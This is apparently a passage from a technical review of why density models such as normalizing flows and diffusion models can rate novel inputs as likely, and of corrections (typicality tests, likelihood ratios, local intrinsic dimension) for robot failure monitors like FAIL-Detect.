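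Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, correctly object that even slight Gaussian noise on the images makes the two distributions overlap, but the overlap may be too small to matter. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and every possible photograph differs from a given house number by about 0.09 per pixel value. The distance between them is then about 5, which lowers the house number's log-density by about 5² / (2 × 0.01²), or 125,000 nats. With this much noise, the two entropies can differ by only about 10,000 nats, so a perfect model would rate the house number far below the photographs. If house numbers are this far from all photographs, misestimation better explains their high ratings.

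*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) gives a good reason to expect such errors. Many different density models fit the same training data, so a single trained model is unreliable away from that data. But the five Glows all made the same mistake about house numbers. If the errors were mostly random, the models should have disagreed, so something in the architecture or the training must push them the same way. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, another type of density model, do give these outliers lower likelihood. Its experiments also show that those models' densities are inaccurate on novel inputs, so giving these outliers lower likelihood does not prove that a density is right.

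Policy embeddings may differ from images in this respect, because the image network need not distinguish scenes that call for the same motion. A failed scene can therefore produce an embedding well within the range of successful ones, even if it looks unlike any photograph of a success. The KL divergence is then moderate, and a perfect density model could assign the failure a higher density than a success. The typical set may therefore matter more for embeddings than it did for images of house numbers. For an embedding far from all successes, such as one from a camera in complete darkness, the misestimation account predicts only that the score will depend on how the flow extrapolates.

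Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. A failure monitor therefore has to rest on an assumption about which embeddings failures produce. For a one-sided alarm on lopO, the assumption is that failures produce embeddings with low learned density.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues explain why different flows could share the same error. A coupling layer achieves a high likelihood when it can predict one part of the input from the other. Flows for images often split the pixels like the squares of a chessboard, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and the easiest way to predict it is to copy their colour. This works on both clothing and digits, and best in areas of uniform colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. The layers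 output especially large scales there, which raises the volume term.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the chessboard with a split into top and bottom halves, which prevents copying from neighbours across most of the image. They trained a three-layer flow on clothing and gave it a handwritten digit. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. The second layer reproduced the top half almost perfectly, although a network that has seen only clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom. It could do so because the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half. They call this coupling-layer co-adaptation, and it lets a flow give high likelihood to images that it cannot really predict.

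When the researchers explicitly trained a flow to give one dataset high likelihood and another low likelihood, it learned to do so. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not include this objective, and many different densities fit the training images equally well. The architecture therefore largely determines which novel images get a high likelihood.

A feature vector has no neighbouring pixels, so if local pixel correlations fully explain the paradox, it should weaken or disappear on policy features, and a dark image should gain no likelihood from being flat. But FAIL-Detect's embedding has another regularity that is easy to learn. It joins two consecutive time steps, so a flow can predict most of the second by copying the first, whatever the scene.

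That prediction is nearly perfect when the robot is motionless. In Square, suppose the 137 differences between the two steps are independent and Gaussian in successful runs. They then lower the log-density by an average of 68.5 nats compared with no change at all. A robot that has stopped moving avoids this reduction, which is enough to offset eight features that are each four standard deviations from normal. Together, those features lower the log-density by about 60 nats more than usual. A gripper stuck in front of an unfamiliar object could therefore get as high a density as one moving normally through a familiar scene. The real effect is probably smaller, because features tend to change together and camera noise keeps their values from being exactly equal at the two steps.

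This prediction also applies to continuous flows like FAIL-Detect's, which have no coupling layers but still have to learn that consecutive steps are similar. However, Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments do not show what likelihood such a flow assigns to an unfamiliar scene.

### High density with almost no probability

A model can give house numbers such high density and still never generate any, because probability is density multiplied by volume, and a dense region can be extremely thin. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) illustrates this with a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussian clusters. The main cluster, representing the training data, is a flat sheet with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other cluster, representing novel data, is a thin thread with a standard deviation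 of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The thread has a tiny probability δ, but its centre is denser than the centre of the sheet whenever ε < σδ.

With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet but produces only one sample in a thousand. Training barely penalizes a model for putting such a thread in the wrong region, because giving that region a thousandth of the probability lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data by only about 0.001 nats. A model can therefore fit its training data extremely well and still have a very dense thread there.

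This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. House numbers and digits are simpler than photographs and clothing in that they vary in fewer independent ways, so they occupy a thinner region. If the novel data varied in more ways than the training data, giving it high density would also give it a lot of probability, and the model would generate it. To explain why the dense region contains real digits, Kamkari and colleagues rely on Kirichenko and colleagues' account of local correlations.

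They also found the paradox in a diffusion model trained on images of clothing, which gave digits higher likelihood than clothing. Such a model has no coupling layers, and its likelihood comes from a continuous flow. FAIL-Detect's use of flow matching is therefore no reason to expect it to avoid the problem.

On this account, a density monitor may miss failures whose embeddings vary less than those from successful runs. A covered camera gives almost the same image features in every frame, so the embedding can change only through the other cameras and the joint readings. If the robot also stops moving, nearly all variation disappears. Clutter or moving people add variation, so the monitor should be more likely to flag them. A test could compare equally novel scenes of both kinds. Geometrically, covered or motionless scenes can have high density, but a flow trained on features may not actually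 assign high density to them.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that we may learn little about an input from its high density, even when the model is perfect. A change of units preserves which of two inputs has the higher density, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can reverse their order because it stretches some regions more than others.

In the earlier gripper example, 11 cm has about 79 times the density of 16 cm when height is measured in centimetres. If we replace each height with its percentile among successful runs, both have a density of 1, because percentiles are spread evenly. If we then squeeze the top 1% of the percentile scale into a tenth of its width, the density of 16 cm, which lies in that range, rises to 10, while the density of 11 cm stays at 1. The new numbers contain exactly the same information, but they make the suspicious height look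 more common than the normal one.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any strictly positive density on a convex region and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the new density equal that score. They propose that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should give the same answer in all such coordinates. Density thresholds and typical-set tests do not meet this requirement, but a ratio of two densities does, because both densities change by the same factor. The proof does not show that failures are common in practice, and they acknowledge that people rarely design input features to mislead a density model.

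The argument applies especially to policy embeddings, because nobody chose their coordinates to suit a density monitor. Engineers could insert an invertible nonlinear layer after a policy's image network and undo it in the next layer. The robot would act exactly as before, but the density of every embedding could change. A density monitor could therefore flag a dark camera under one policy but not under another that behaves identically. Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem can remain even with few features that contain only task-relevant information.

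Working in noise space does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a rearrangement of space that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps an inlier with an outlier. Applying this rearrangement after a perfect flow gives another perfect flow that also turns successful embeddings into standard Gaussian noise. The two flows assign the same density to every embedding, so lopO is unchanged. But they can map the same embedding to noise vectors of very different lengths, so logpZO may raise an alarm with only one of the flows.

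## Whether the paradox carries over to policy features

Density models fit to an image classifier's features instead of pixels usually assign novel images a lower likelihood than familiar ones. The margin depends heavily on the encoder, the network that turns images into features. Policy features are a harder case because their encoder learns from demonstrations and only has to help predict actions. FAIL-Detect's robot tests suggest that a flow assigns low likelihood to some novel scenes, but the tests didn't include dark, covered or frozen cameras, where the paradox is most plausible.

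### Flows on classifier features

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their tests with features in place of pixels. They passed CIFAR-10 photographs, SVHN house numbers and CelebA celebrity portraits through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept 1,792 features per image. They trained a RealNVP flow on each set's features and scored the other two sets. With photographs for training and house numbers as the novel set, the AUROC rose from 6.0% on pixels to 73.3% on features. The other five pairings reached at least 99.98%, including portraits against house numbers, which had scored 6.3% on pixels.

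The lower dimension can't explain this improvement, because 1,792 features are still more than half the 3,072 pixel values of an image. But 73.3% is not a strong result, since the house number still gets a higher likelihood than the photograph in about 27% of random pairings.

Two later studies used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 itself. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) fitted a Glow model to the features just before the classifier's output. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) fitted a diffusion model and computed likelihoods by following its continuous flow to noise. It reports both the full log-likelihood, which corresponds to lopO, and the likelihood of the noise vector alone, which ranks inputs in the same order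 as logpZO with full inversion.

| Study | Input | Score | AUROC, photographs against house numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Pixels | RealNVP likelihood | 6.0 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | EfficientNet features | RealNVP likelihood | 73.3 |
| Cook and colleagues | ResNet-18 features | Glow likelihood | 85.6 |
| Cook and colleagues | ResNet-18 features, scaled to length 1 | Glow likelihood | 96.5 |
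| Järve and colleagues | ResNet-18 features | Full likelihood | 93.3 |
| Järve and colleagues | ResNet-18 features | Likelihood of the noise vector | 93.9 |
| Järve and colleagues | ResNet-18 features | Distance to nearest neighbours | 92.7 |

The reversal disappears in every row that uses features. In the last row, the plain distance to the nearest training examples does almost as well as the diffusion model, which suggests that the features account for most of the improvement.

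House numbers are an easy test, however, because they look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. Järve and colleagues also used ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as the familiar data and tested novel images chosen to resemble it. The full likelihood scored 52.2%, barely better than chance, and the noise vector scored 59.1%. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 70.9%, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 81.6%. The features therefore differed between familiar and novel images, but the diffusion model missed most of that difference. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. The ImageNet-200 results are probably the better guide to how a robot monitor would perform, because a nut resting on its rod at a slight tilt is much closer to a success than a house number is to a photograph of a horse.

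The noise vector did better than the full likelihood in four of the six main comparisons. This agrees with FAIL-Detect, where logpZO beat lopO.

### Scaling and training length

Cook and colleagues found that dividing each feature vector by its length greatly improved detection on some data. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it raised the AUROC against iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, from 49.8% to 81.8%. With Swin-T, a transformer classifier, it slightly lowered the AUROC on two of four novel datasets.

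Their explanation is that the length of a classifier's feature vector reflects the network's confidence, while its direction reflects what is in the image. A flow trained on raw features may rate a very long vector as unlikely, even if it comes from a clear picture of a cat. If novel images make the classifier less confident, their vectors would be short, and the flow could make the opposite error by rating them as ordinary.

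A policy does not assign class confidences, so the length of its embedding cannot reflect them, and the embedding also contains joint readings. Suppose the image features have a length of 10 and the joint readings a length of 1. If a bright lamp doubles the image features, dividing the whole embedding by its length makes the scaled joint readings almost half what they were before, although the robot has not moved. An engineer could avoid this by scaling each camera's features separately. That would still discard any warning carried by the length, for example if a dark camera produces unusually short vectors.

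When Cook and colleagues trained one flow for 1,000 epochs, its AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 96.1% after the first epoch to 84.4%. The likelihood it assigned to the house numbers rose during training. Detection peaked long before the validation loss started to rise, so ordinary early stopping would not have helped. They therefore train for a single epoch. They describe their method as needing no novel data, but they discovered the benefit of short training by scoring novel data.

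The drop in AUROC is a more serious problem than the rising likelihood of house-number images. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, and as a flow fits this thin surface more tightly, density rises for both novel and familiar vectors. Overfitting may partly explain the drop in AUROC, since the likelihoods of training and validation images also drifted apart.

Diffusion models show the opposite trend. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) trained diffusion models with different sizes, learning rates and training lengths, and found that those with a better fit also detected novel images better. In one test by Järve and colleagues, the full likelihood could not separate familiar from novel images after 59 epochs but could after 1,999. The noise vector already showed some separation at epoch 59,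 and Järve and colleagues attribute this to diffusion models learning the noisier levels first.

FAIL-Detect's flow also learns by regression on noisy mixtures, so its training is probably closer to a diffusion model's than to Glow's. But it trains for hundreds or thousands of epochs on data far less varied than ImageNet. Scoring a few deliberately altered scenes with checkpoints saved during training would show whether it trains for too long.

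Training can also fail. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022) trained RealNVP on image embeddings in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, and the model produced invalid numbers after about 50 epochs. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. They do not identify the cause, but the unbounded density on a thin surface could explain it.

### The encoder matters more than the density model

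Ding and colleagues applied one type of diffusion model to many encoders. The first five rows of the table use ImageNet photographs as familiar data and give the average AUROC over four novel image sets. The last two rows use healthy tissue as familiar data and tumour tissue as novel data. MAE, DINO, DINOv2 and Uni learned from unlabelled images.

| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood (%) | Nearest-neighbour distance (%) |
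|---|---|---|
| MAE | 63.8 | 66.6 |
| DINO | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| DINOv2 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
| ViT classifier | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| ResNet-50d classifier | 83.2 | 89.7 |
| DINO, on tissue | 61.3 | 60.8 |
| Uni (trained on tissue), on tissue | 89.4 | 88.4 |

Changing the encoder moves the result by up to 31 points, compared with at most 6.5 for changing the score. In the tissue results, DINO's features barely distinguish tumours from healthy tissue even though it learned from a huge variety of photographs, presumably because its training never rewarded such fine distinctions. A robot's general-purpose encoder may be similarly poor at telling a seated nut from a tilted one.

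The paradox reappears with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. With iNaturalist as the novel set, the likelihood had an AUROC of 41.4%, so the novel photograph got the higher likelihood in most pairs. Nearest-neighbour distance also fell below chance, at 48.0%. MAE may mix the two sets together, or the cause may be geometric. In a standard Gaussian with 274 dimensions, two ordinary samples are typically 23.4 apart, while the centre is about 16.6 from each of them. A novel vector near the centre is therefore closer to the training data than a new familiar vector would be, so nearest-neighbour distance can fail for the same reason as the likelihood.

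Likelihood also did worse than nearest-neighbour distance on all three convolutional classifiers that Ding and colleagues tested. They suggest that the higher dimension of these features, 2,048 or more, may require a larger density model. FAIL-Detect uses a convolutional ResNet for every task except spill wiping, and its towel-folding embedding has 4,176 dimensions.

To find out what makes an encoder suitable, Cook and colleagues fitted flows to the features of 80 ImageNet classifiers and tested them on photographs of textures. Detection was better when images of the same class formed tight clusters (a correlation of 0.72) and worse when features spread over more of the available space (−0.68). A classifier's accuracy had almost no correlation with how tightly it clustered its classes. If the same holds for policies, a high success rate won't indicate whether a policy's features suit a density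 monitor.

Engineers rarely know in advance which changes a robot will encounter, so they can't easily choose the best encoder for detecting those changes. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) addresses this by fitting diffusion models to features from CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50 and using the most extreme score to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

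### How policy features differ

A policy for the Square task is trained on scenes with only one kind of nut, one rod and one table, so its embeddings of familiar scenes may occupy a small region. That should make them easier to model, but the encoder may also map novel scenes into the same region. The tests on classifier features don't show which effect is stronger, because a classifier has to preserve whatever distinguishes its classes, and even one trained only on CIFAR-10 had to tell ten kinds of object apart.

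Because the embedding also contains the robot's state, its log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log p(image, state) = log p(state) + log p(image | state).

Suppose a failure makes the image part 20 nats more likely and the state part 50 nats less likely than in an ordinary success. The total falls by 30 nats, and the monitor may raise an alarm. Detection then appears to work, even though the flow assigned a higher likelihood to a novel image than to a familiar one. This could happen in practice, given how much some of Xu and colleagues' scores depended on the gripper reading. A visual failure that left the gripper reading unchanged would expose the problem.

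Observations from the same run are also strongly correlated. If 200 demonstrations last 150 steps each, they provide 30,000 embeddings but only 200 independent runs. A flow can memorise these runs and still score well on a validation set drawn from the same demonstrations, because each held-out embedding has near-copies in the training data. New successful rollouts then get lower likelihoods than expected. FAIL-Detect limits the resulting false alarms by calibrating its threshold on new rollouts, but the higher threshold will also let more failures go undetected.

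### What the robot results show directly

A direct test would compare log-likelihoods from successful runs in familiar conditions, failed runs, and runs with a novel scene. Xu and colleagues compute lopO for all three but report only its accuracy and detection time. Their score curves show logpZO but not lopO, so it is unclear whether any novel scene received a higher log-likelihood than a familiar success.

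Xu and colleagues' best evidence against the paradox comes from their hardware tests. Successful rollouts with a crumpled towel or an unfamiliar green one often had higher, more suspicious scores than successes in familiar conditions, the opposite of what happened with the house numbers. However, they describe this pattern for their scores in general, and many of these rollouts were also slow or jerky, so the joint readings could have raised the scores even if the images had no effect.

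After the simulated camera moved by 10 cm, the original alarm band still worked well, so the monitor must not have raised alarms on many successful rollouts with the new view. The encoder may have been insensitive to the shift, the flow may have assigned high likelihood to the shifted features, or the shift may have been small compared with ordinary variation.

None of these changes simplifies the scene. A crumpled towel and a blue spatula add visual detail, and a raised camera leaves the amount of detail much the same. A covered lens or a camera stuck on one frame would test the paradox better, but FAIL-Detect included neither.

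### Four causes of a missed failure

A low detection rate does not prove that the paradox has occurred, because a monitor can miss a failure for four reasons:

- The threshold is too loose. The failure scores higher than most successes but not high enough to trigger an alarm.
- The density model rates the failure's embeddings as likely, although they differ from those of successes.
- The encoder erased the difference between a failed scene and a successful one.
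- The failure stays within familiar states, as when a gripper hovers over a nut for too long.

Engineers can tell these apart offline with a few dozen failed rollouts of the same kind. They compute the AUROC of three scores, taking the highest value of each score from each rollout. The first is the monitor's score. The other two are the outputs of classifiers trained to separate failures from successes, one using single embeddings and the other using the original images and joint readings. Both classifiers are tested on rollouts held out from training.

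| Cause of the misses | Monitor's score | Classifier on embeddings | Classifier on images and joint readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold too loose | high | high | high |
| Density model rates novel embeddings as likely | low | high | high |
| Encoder erased the difference | low | low | high |
| Failure stays within familiar states | low | low | low |

Scoring a rollout by its highest output makes failures such as hovering hard to detect. A classifier can learn to associate frames of the gripper above the nut with failure, because failed rollouts contain many more of them. But the gripper also passes over the nut in every successful rollout, so the highest outputs will be about the same for both kinds of rollout. Engineers should also cut all rollouts to the same length, as in *SAFE*.

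A low score for either classifier may only mean that it had too few examples. For the images, a person can check this by looking at single frames in random order and guessing which come from failures. If the person can tell but the classifier can't, the classifier probably needs more data.

The second row needs a further check, because even a perfect density model can produce it. Suppose successful embeddings are standard Gaussian in 274 dimensions, and a failure shifts one coordinate by three standard deviations. A classifier trained to use the shifted coordinate separates single embeddings with an AUROC of 98%. The density score sums contributions from all 274 coordinates, so their ordinary variation mostly hides the shift, and its AUROC is only about 61%. This drop comes from dilution and isn't evidence of the paradox. Only an AUROC clearly below 50% shows that the failures look more normal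 than the successes.

### Applying the tests to published results

Published results cover only parts of this table, but they can rule out some causes. On the Square task, Xu and colleagues found that PCA-kmeans, the clustering baseline, marked most rollouts as successes because its scores barely separated successes from failures. logpZO separated them better using the same embeddings, so the encoder had kept at least some of the information that PCA-kmeans missed.

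Thresholds explain some of logpZO's misses in simulation. When Xu and colleagues raised α, the permitted false alarm rate, from 0.01 to 0.10, the monitor caught more failures but also flagged more successful rollouts. On hardware, changing α had little effect. With 13 calibration rollouts, the usual conformal rule sets the threshold at the largest observed deviation when α is between about 0.07 and 0.14. For smaller α, it requires a value above the largest deviation. Capping the threshold at the largest deviation would therefore make it the same for every α tested. A loose threshold could still have caused the hardware misses, but checking this requires the raw scores.

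The weak results for logpZO in *SAFE* are AUROC values, which do not depend on a threshold, so a loose threshold cannot explain them. On real-robot tasks seen in training, logpZO trailed SAFE's detector by 22 points, so the policies' features evidently contained information about failure that the flow score did not use. But logpZO's AUROC of 64.4% is above chance, which fits dilution better than a reversal. On unseen real-robot tasks, even SAFE's detector reached only 64.2%. The features may lack the relevant information there, or the detector may have learned signs of failure that do not apply to new tasks.

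In Seligmann and colleagues' Mixer task, the Gaussian clearly beat the flow on the same π0.5 features. This result is a better candidate for a fault in the density model, because dilution affects both scores and so does not easily explain the gap. The gap could still be the result of one bad training run, and the flow did better than the Gaussian on Cups.

### Weighing the two views

Besides the image results, a theoretical argument supports trusting likelihood on features. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by density gives the best possible AUROC if novel inputs are spread evenly over the feature space. This is because the ideal score is the ratio of novel to familiar density, and when the novel density is constant, only the familiar density affects the ranking.

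The assumption is implausible for robot failures. A failing rollout usually starts in a familiar state and drifts away from it, so its embeddings will tend to cluster near successful ones. They can even be more concentrated than the successful ones, as the faulty gripper's closing heights were in the earlier example, where a perfect density model gets an AUROC of only 30%. The proof also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Järve and colleagues acknowledge.

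The paradox could persist unnoticed because the tests have gaps. Joint readings can hide it, the hardware changes mostly added visual detail, and average accuracy does not show why a monitor missed a failure. MAE also shows that a density model can assign higher likelihood to novel inputs than to familiar ones in feature space. But the robot results contain no clear example of the paradox.

A general reversal like the one with house numbers seems unlikely for policy features, because it would be hard to reconcile with logpZO's performance or with the higher scores for unfamiliar towels. Dilution and differences lost in the encoder are probably more common reasons for missed failures. It is still unclear whether a reversal occurs when scenes become simpler or stop changing, and the classifier results and FAIL-Detect's tests provide little evidence against one.

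Engineers could test these scenes without running a robot. They would take recorded successful rollouts and replace one camera's images with black frames or a single repeated frame, leaving the joint readings unchanged. They would then encode the altered images and compare lopO and logpZO with their original values at the same time steps. Because only the images differ, any change in the scores would come from them. If lopO fell below its original value, the flow would be rating a black or frozen camera feed as more normal than a working one.

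## Corrections to the density score

A density monitor that rates some failures as normal needs a different score, different features or a different flow. Researchers have proposed all three kinds of correction, mostly for images, but each relies on assumptions that policy embeddings may not meet.

### What recalibration cannot fix

Changing the alarm threshold does not help if failures get higher density scores than successes. For example, the faulty gripper from earlier closes at the usual mean height of 10 cm, but with a standard deviation of 1 cm instead of 2 cm. A monitor that uses the exact density of successful heights raises an alarm when a height is too far from 10 cm, so it flags successes more often than failures at any threshold.

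| Successful closings flagged | Distance from 10 cm that triggers an alarm | Faulty closings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 cm | 0.009% |
| 20% | 2.6 cm | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.3 cm | 18% |

Conformal calibration amounts to choosing a row of this table. It controls the value in the first column, but in every row the monitor flags a smaller share of faulty closings than of successful ones. FAIL-Detect's time-varying band measures each score against the mean for its time step, so it can change the order of embeddings from different steps but not of embeddings from the same step.

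### Alarms on both sides

A typicality test flags inputs that are unusually likely as well as those that are unusually unlikely. Nalisnick and colleagues score an input by its distance from the typical set, which requires the model's entropy, and they estimate the entropy by averaging −log p over the training data. This worked better than averaging over the model's own samples, probably because it centres the test on the scores that real data receive, even if the model fits the data imperfectly. The test does not require examples of failures or a second model.

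FAIL-Detect could easily raise alarms on both sides of its band, because Xu and colleagues already define a lower edge at the lowest score seen in calibration. Currently, only scores above the upper edge raise an alarm. Scores tend to vary asymmetrically, so the upper and lower sides should have separate widths. Limiting false alarms to 2.5% on each side requires at least 39 calibration rollouts, more than either towel-folding band had.

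For the 274-dimensional Square embedding, a two-sided test at 5% raises an alarm when the squared length of z is below 230 or above 322. When an arm blocks a camera and 64 noise coordinates drop to nearly zero, as in the earlier example, this test flags about 84% of frames, while the one-sided test with its limit at 314 flags almost none. If the nut also slips, as it does in that example, usually neither test raises an alarm. One-step logpZO gains little from a lower limit, because its ideal score is zero for every embedding.

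Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test for more than 500 dimensions and more than 25,000 training examples. It can still work in the Square task, which has 274 dimensions, but it is less sensitive there. If every noise coordinate has 10% less spread than usual, the squared length falls by 2.2 standard deviations in the Square task and by 8.7 in towel folding, which has 4,176 dimensions.

A version of the test that uses only the length of z amounts to a two-sided logpZO. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this version flagged 19% of batches of ten house-number images, while the test on the full likelihood flagged all of them. Leaving out the volume term can therefore remove information that a two-sided test needs.

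### Windows of consecutive frames

Typicality tests are much stronger on batches than on single inputs. The full-likelihood test flagged only 42% of pairs of house numbers. For the faulty gripper, a two-sided test at the 5% level catches about 5% of single faulty closings, which is no better than chance. Averaging the log-density over ten independent closings raises the detection rate to 78%.

Consecutive embeddings from a robot are not independent, so averaging the score over a window reduces its noise less than it would for independent frames. Suppose the squared length at one step has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, 0.81 with the one after, and so on. Ten frames then carry as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The standard deviation of their average is 20.0, compared with 23.4 for a single frame and 7.4 for the average of ten independent frames. A threshold set by assuming independence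 would flag 47% of ordinary windows instead of 5%.

Engineers can avoid these false alarms by calibrating on windows from whole successful rollouts, but this does not restore the lost sensitivity. A long window also delays the alarm. FAIL-Detect computes a score only when the robot replans. If that happens every eight steps, ten scores span 72 steps, almost half of a successful Square rollout. Averaging is better suited to lasting faults such as a scratched lens, where an engineer can combine scores from several nearly independent rollouts.

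### Separating the parts of the likelihood

A typicality test fails when novel inputs get a log-likelihood typical of the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on celebrity portraits gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same log-likelihoods as portraits, and they saw this as a fundamental limitation of likelihoods. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the problem to adding the base term and the volume term. The photographs had unusual values of the two terms, but the differences cancelled in the sum.

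The method computes three numbers for each training image: the log-likelihood, the base term and the volume term. It then fits a simple density to each number and adds the log densities, so an input looks suspicious if any of its numbers is rare. In separating portraits from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 40.4% for the likelihood, 63.4% for the typicality test and 86.1% for this method. A variant that scores the three numbers jointly with a one-class support vector machine reached 94.9%.

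The same cancellation could occur in a robot monitor. In the Square task, the base term has a standard deviation of about 12 nats across successes. Suppose the volume term has a standard deviation of 10 nats. A failure that lowers the base term by 50 nats and raises the volume term by 50 would leave lopO unchanged, although each term would be at least four standard deviations from its average for successes.

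FAIL-Detect's flow provides both terms, but the paper tests lopO and logpZO as separate scores. Combining them would require only a few one-dimensional densities, which engineers should fit to new successful rollouts in case the flow has memorised the demonstrations. The volume term must also be accurate. In the spill task, estimating it with a single random probe could add enough noise to hide much of the signal. Engineers could apply the same idea to the embedding, with one density for the joint readings and another for the image features, so that a very ordinary gripper reading could not compensate for an unusual image.

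### Likelihood ratios

Instead of splitting the likelihood, a likelihood ratio compares two density models so that regularities learned by both cancel out. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the score

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the ordinary model and p₀ is a background model. They train the background model on the same data after replacing some of the values at random, usually 10 to 20%. This destroys much of the meaningful content but preserves general statistics, such as how much of an image is black. In their clothing model, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood, which helps explain why digits scored so well. The ratio raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 9% to 99%. On DNA from unknown bacteria, it raised the AUROC from 63% to 76%.

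In FAIL-Detect's embedding, the background regularity is the similarity between consecutive time steps. In the earlier example, this similarity masked eight abnormal features when the robot was motionless. The next table adds a background model that correctly models the differences between time steps but gives those eight features twice their true spread.

| Change from an ordinary success | Success model | Background model | Ratio |
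|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops moving | +68.5 | +68.5 | 0 |
| Eight features are far from normal | −60 | −15 | −45 |
| Both | +8.5 | +53.5 | −45 |

The ratio reveals the strange features even when the robot has stopped, but this depends on the background model. If that model also assumes twice the true spread for the differences between steps, its log density rises by only 17 nats when the robot stops, and the ratio ends up 6 nats above normal. Random replacement would encourage this error, because changing a feature at one time step means it no longer matches its value at the other. To avoid this, engineers would have to change the feature at both steps together.

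Density ratios do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but they need tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using novel data different from the novel data in the test. For example, they used greyscale photographs to tune the rate before testing on images of house numbers. They also suggest using simulated novel data. For a robot, engineers would need to collect or simulate some altered scenes or failures.

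SAFE's success-minus-failure score applies a similar idea to policy features, but it requires failed rollouts and only approximates a likelihood ratio. Its weak results on real robots therefore do not show whether likelihood ratios work.

Another correction replaces the background model with an image-compression program. Simple images make small files, so subtracting the file size from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits, removes some of the advantage simple images have in the score. This does not transfer directly to embeddings, because image compressors exploit similarities between neighbouring pixels and the order of the numbers in an embedding is arbitrary. Shuffling the numbers or rounding them more finely would change the file size. A compressor suited to embeddings would need its own background model of which feature values are common.

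Compressing the raw camera images could still provide a separate warning. A black frame compresses to almost nothing, and two identical frames suggest a frozen camera.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues pair the likelihood with the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which the model spreads probability around an input. Their detector flags an input if either value is too low. In their earlier example of a sheet and a thread, the thread's centre has a high density but an LID of only 1, compared with 2 for the sheet, so the detector flags it because of its LID.

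For a diffusion model, they estimate the LID in four steps:

1. Make more than d slightly noisy copies of the input, where d is its dimension.
2. Use the model to compute the slope of the log-density at each copy. These slopes point back towards the surface on which the model has concentrated its probability.
3. Count the independent directions among the slopes, ignoring very weak ones. This gives the number of directions perpendicular to the surface.
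4. Subtract that number from d.

The method needs no failure examples or second model, and it sets the cutoff for weak directions from the training data. FAIL-Detect's flow could supply the slopes, because the ideal velocity determines them. But this would take at least 275 network evaluations per embedding in the Square task and 6,733 in the spill task. The evaluations can run in parallel, which makes the computation feasible for Square.

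Policy embeddings also raise problems that the image tests did not cover. If every demonstration places the nut on the rod in the same way, the embeddings vary in few directions at that moment. A fixed LID limit could then flag a precise, successful placement as a failure, so the limit would have to vary over the task. The LID might also miss a frozen camera, because it describes the model's density around one embedding, and a frozen image that was ordinary when captured may still produce an ordinary embedding.

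### How the corrections compare on images

The next table gives the AUROC in percent for a hard case, where the plain likelihood fails, and an easy one, where it works.

| Comparison by | Score | Photograph model, house numbers novel | House-number model, photographs novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar and colleagues | Likelihood | 6.4 | 99.0 |
| | Typicality test | 87.0 | 97.0 |
| | Likelihood ratio | 6.4 | 81.9 |
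| | Several statistics | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| Kamkari and colleagues | Likelihood | 6.3 | 98.7 |
| | Likelihood ratio | 29.9 | 30.2 |
| | Compression | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| | Likelihood with LID | 93.6 | 98.7 |

Ren and colleagues reported 93.0% for their ratio in the hard case, far above either figure in the table. They used PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, while both later comparisons used flows. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that other kinds of model cannot separate background from content the way PixelCNN++ does. The ratio may therefore work less well for FAIL-Detect, which also uses a flow.

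The LID result is optimistic because, for each false alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves on the novel images. One possible pair sets the LID limit so low that it never triggers, which leaves only the likelihood test. On this measure, the correction can therefore never do worse than the plain likelihood. A deployed monitor has to set both thresholds using successes alone and divide its false alarms between them.

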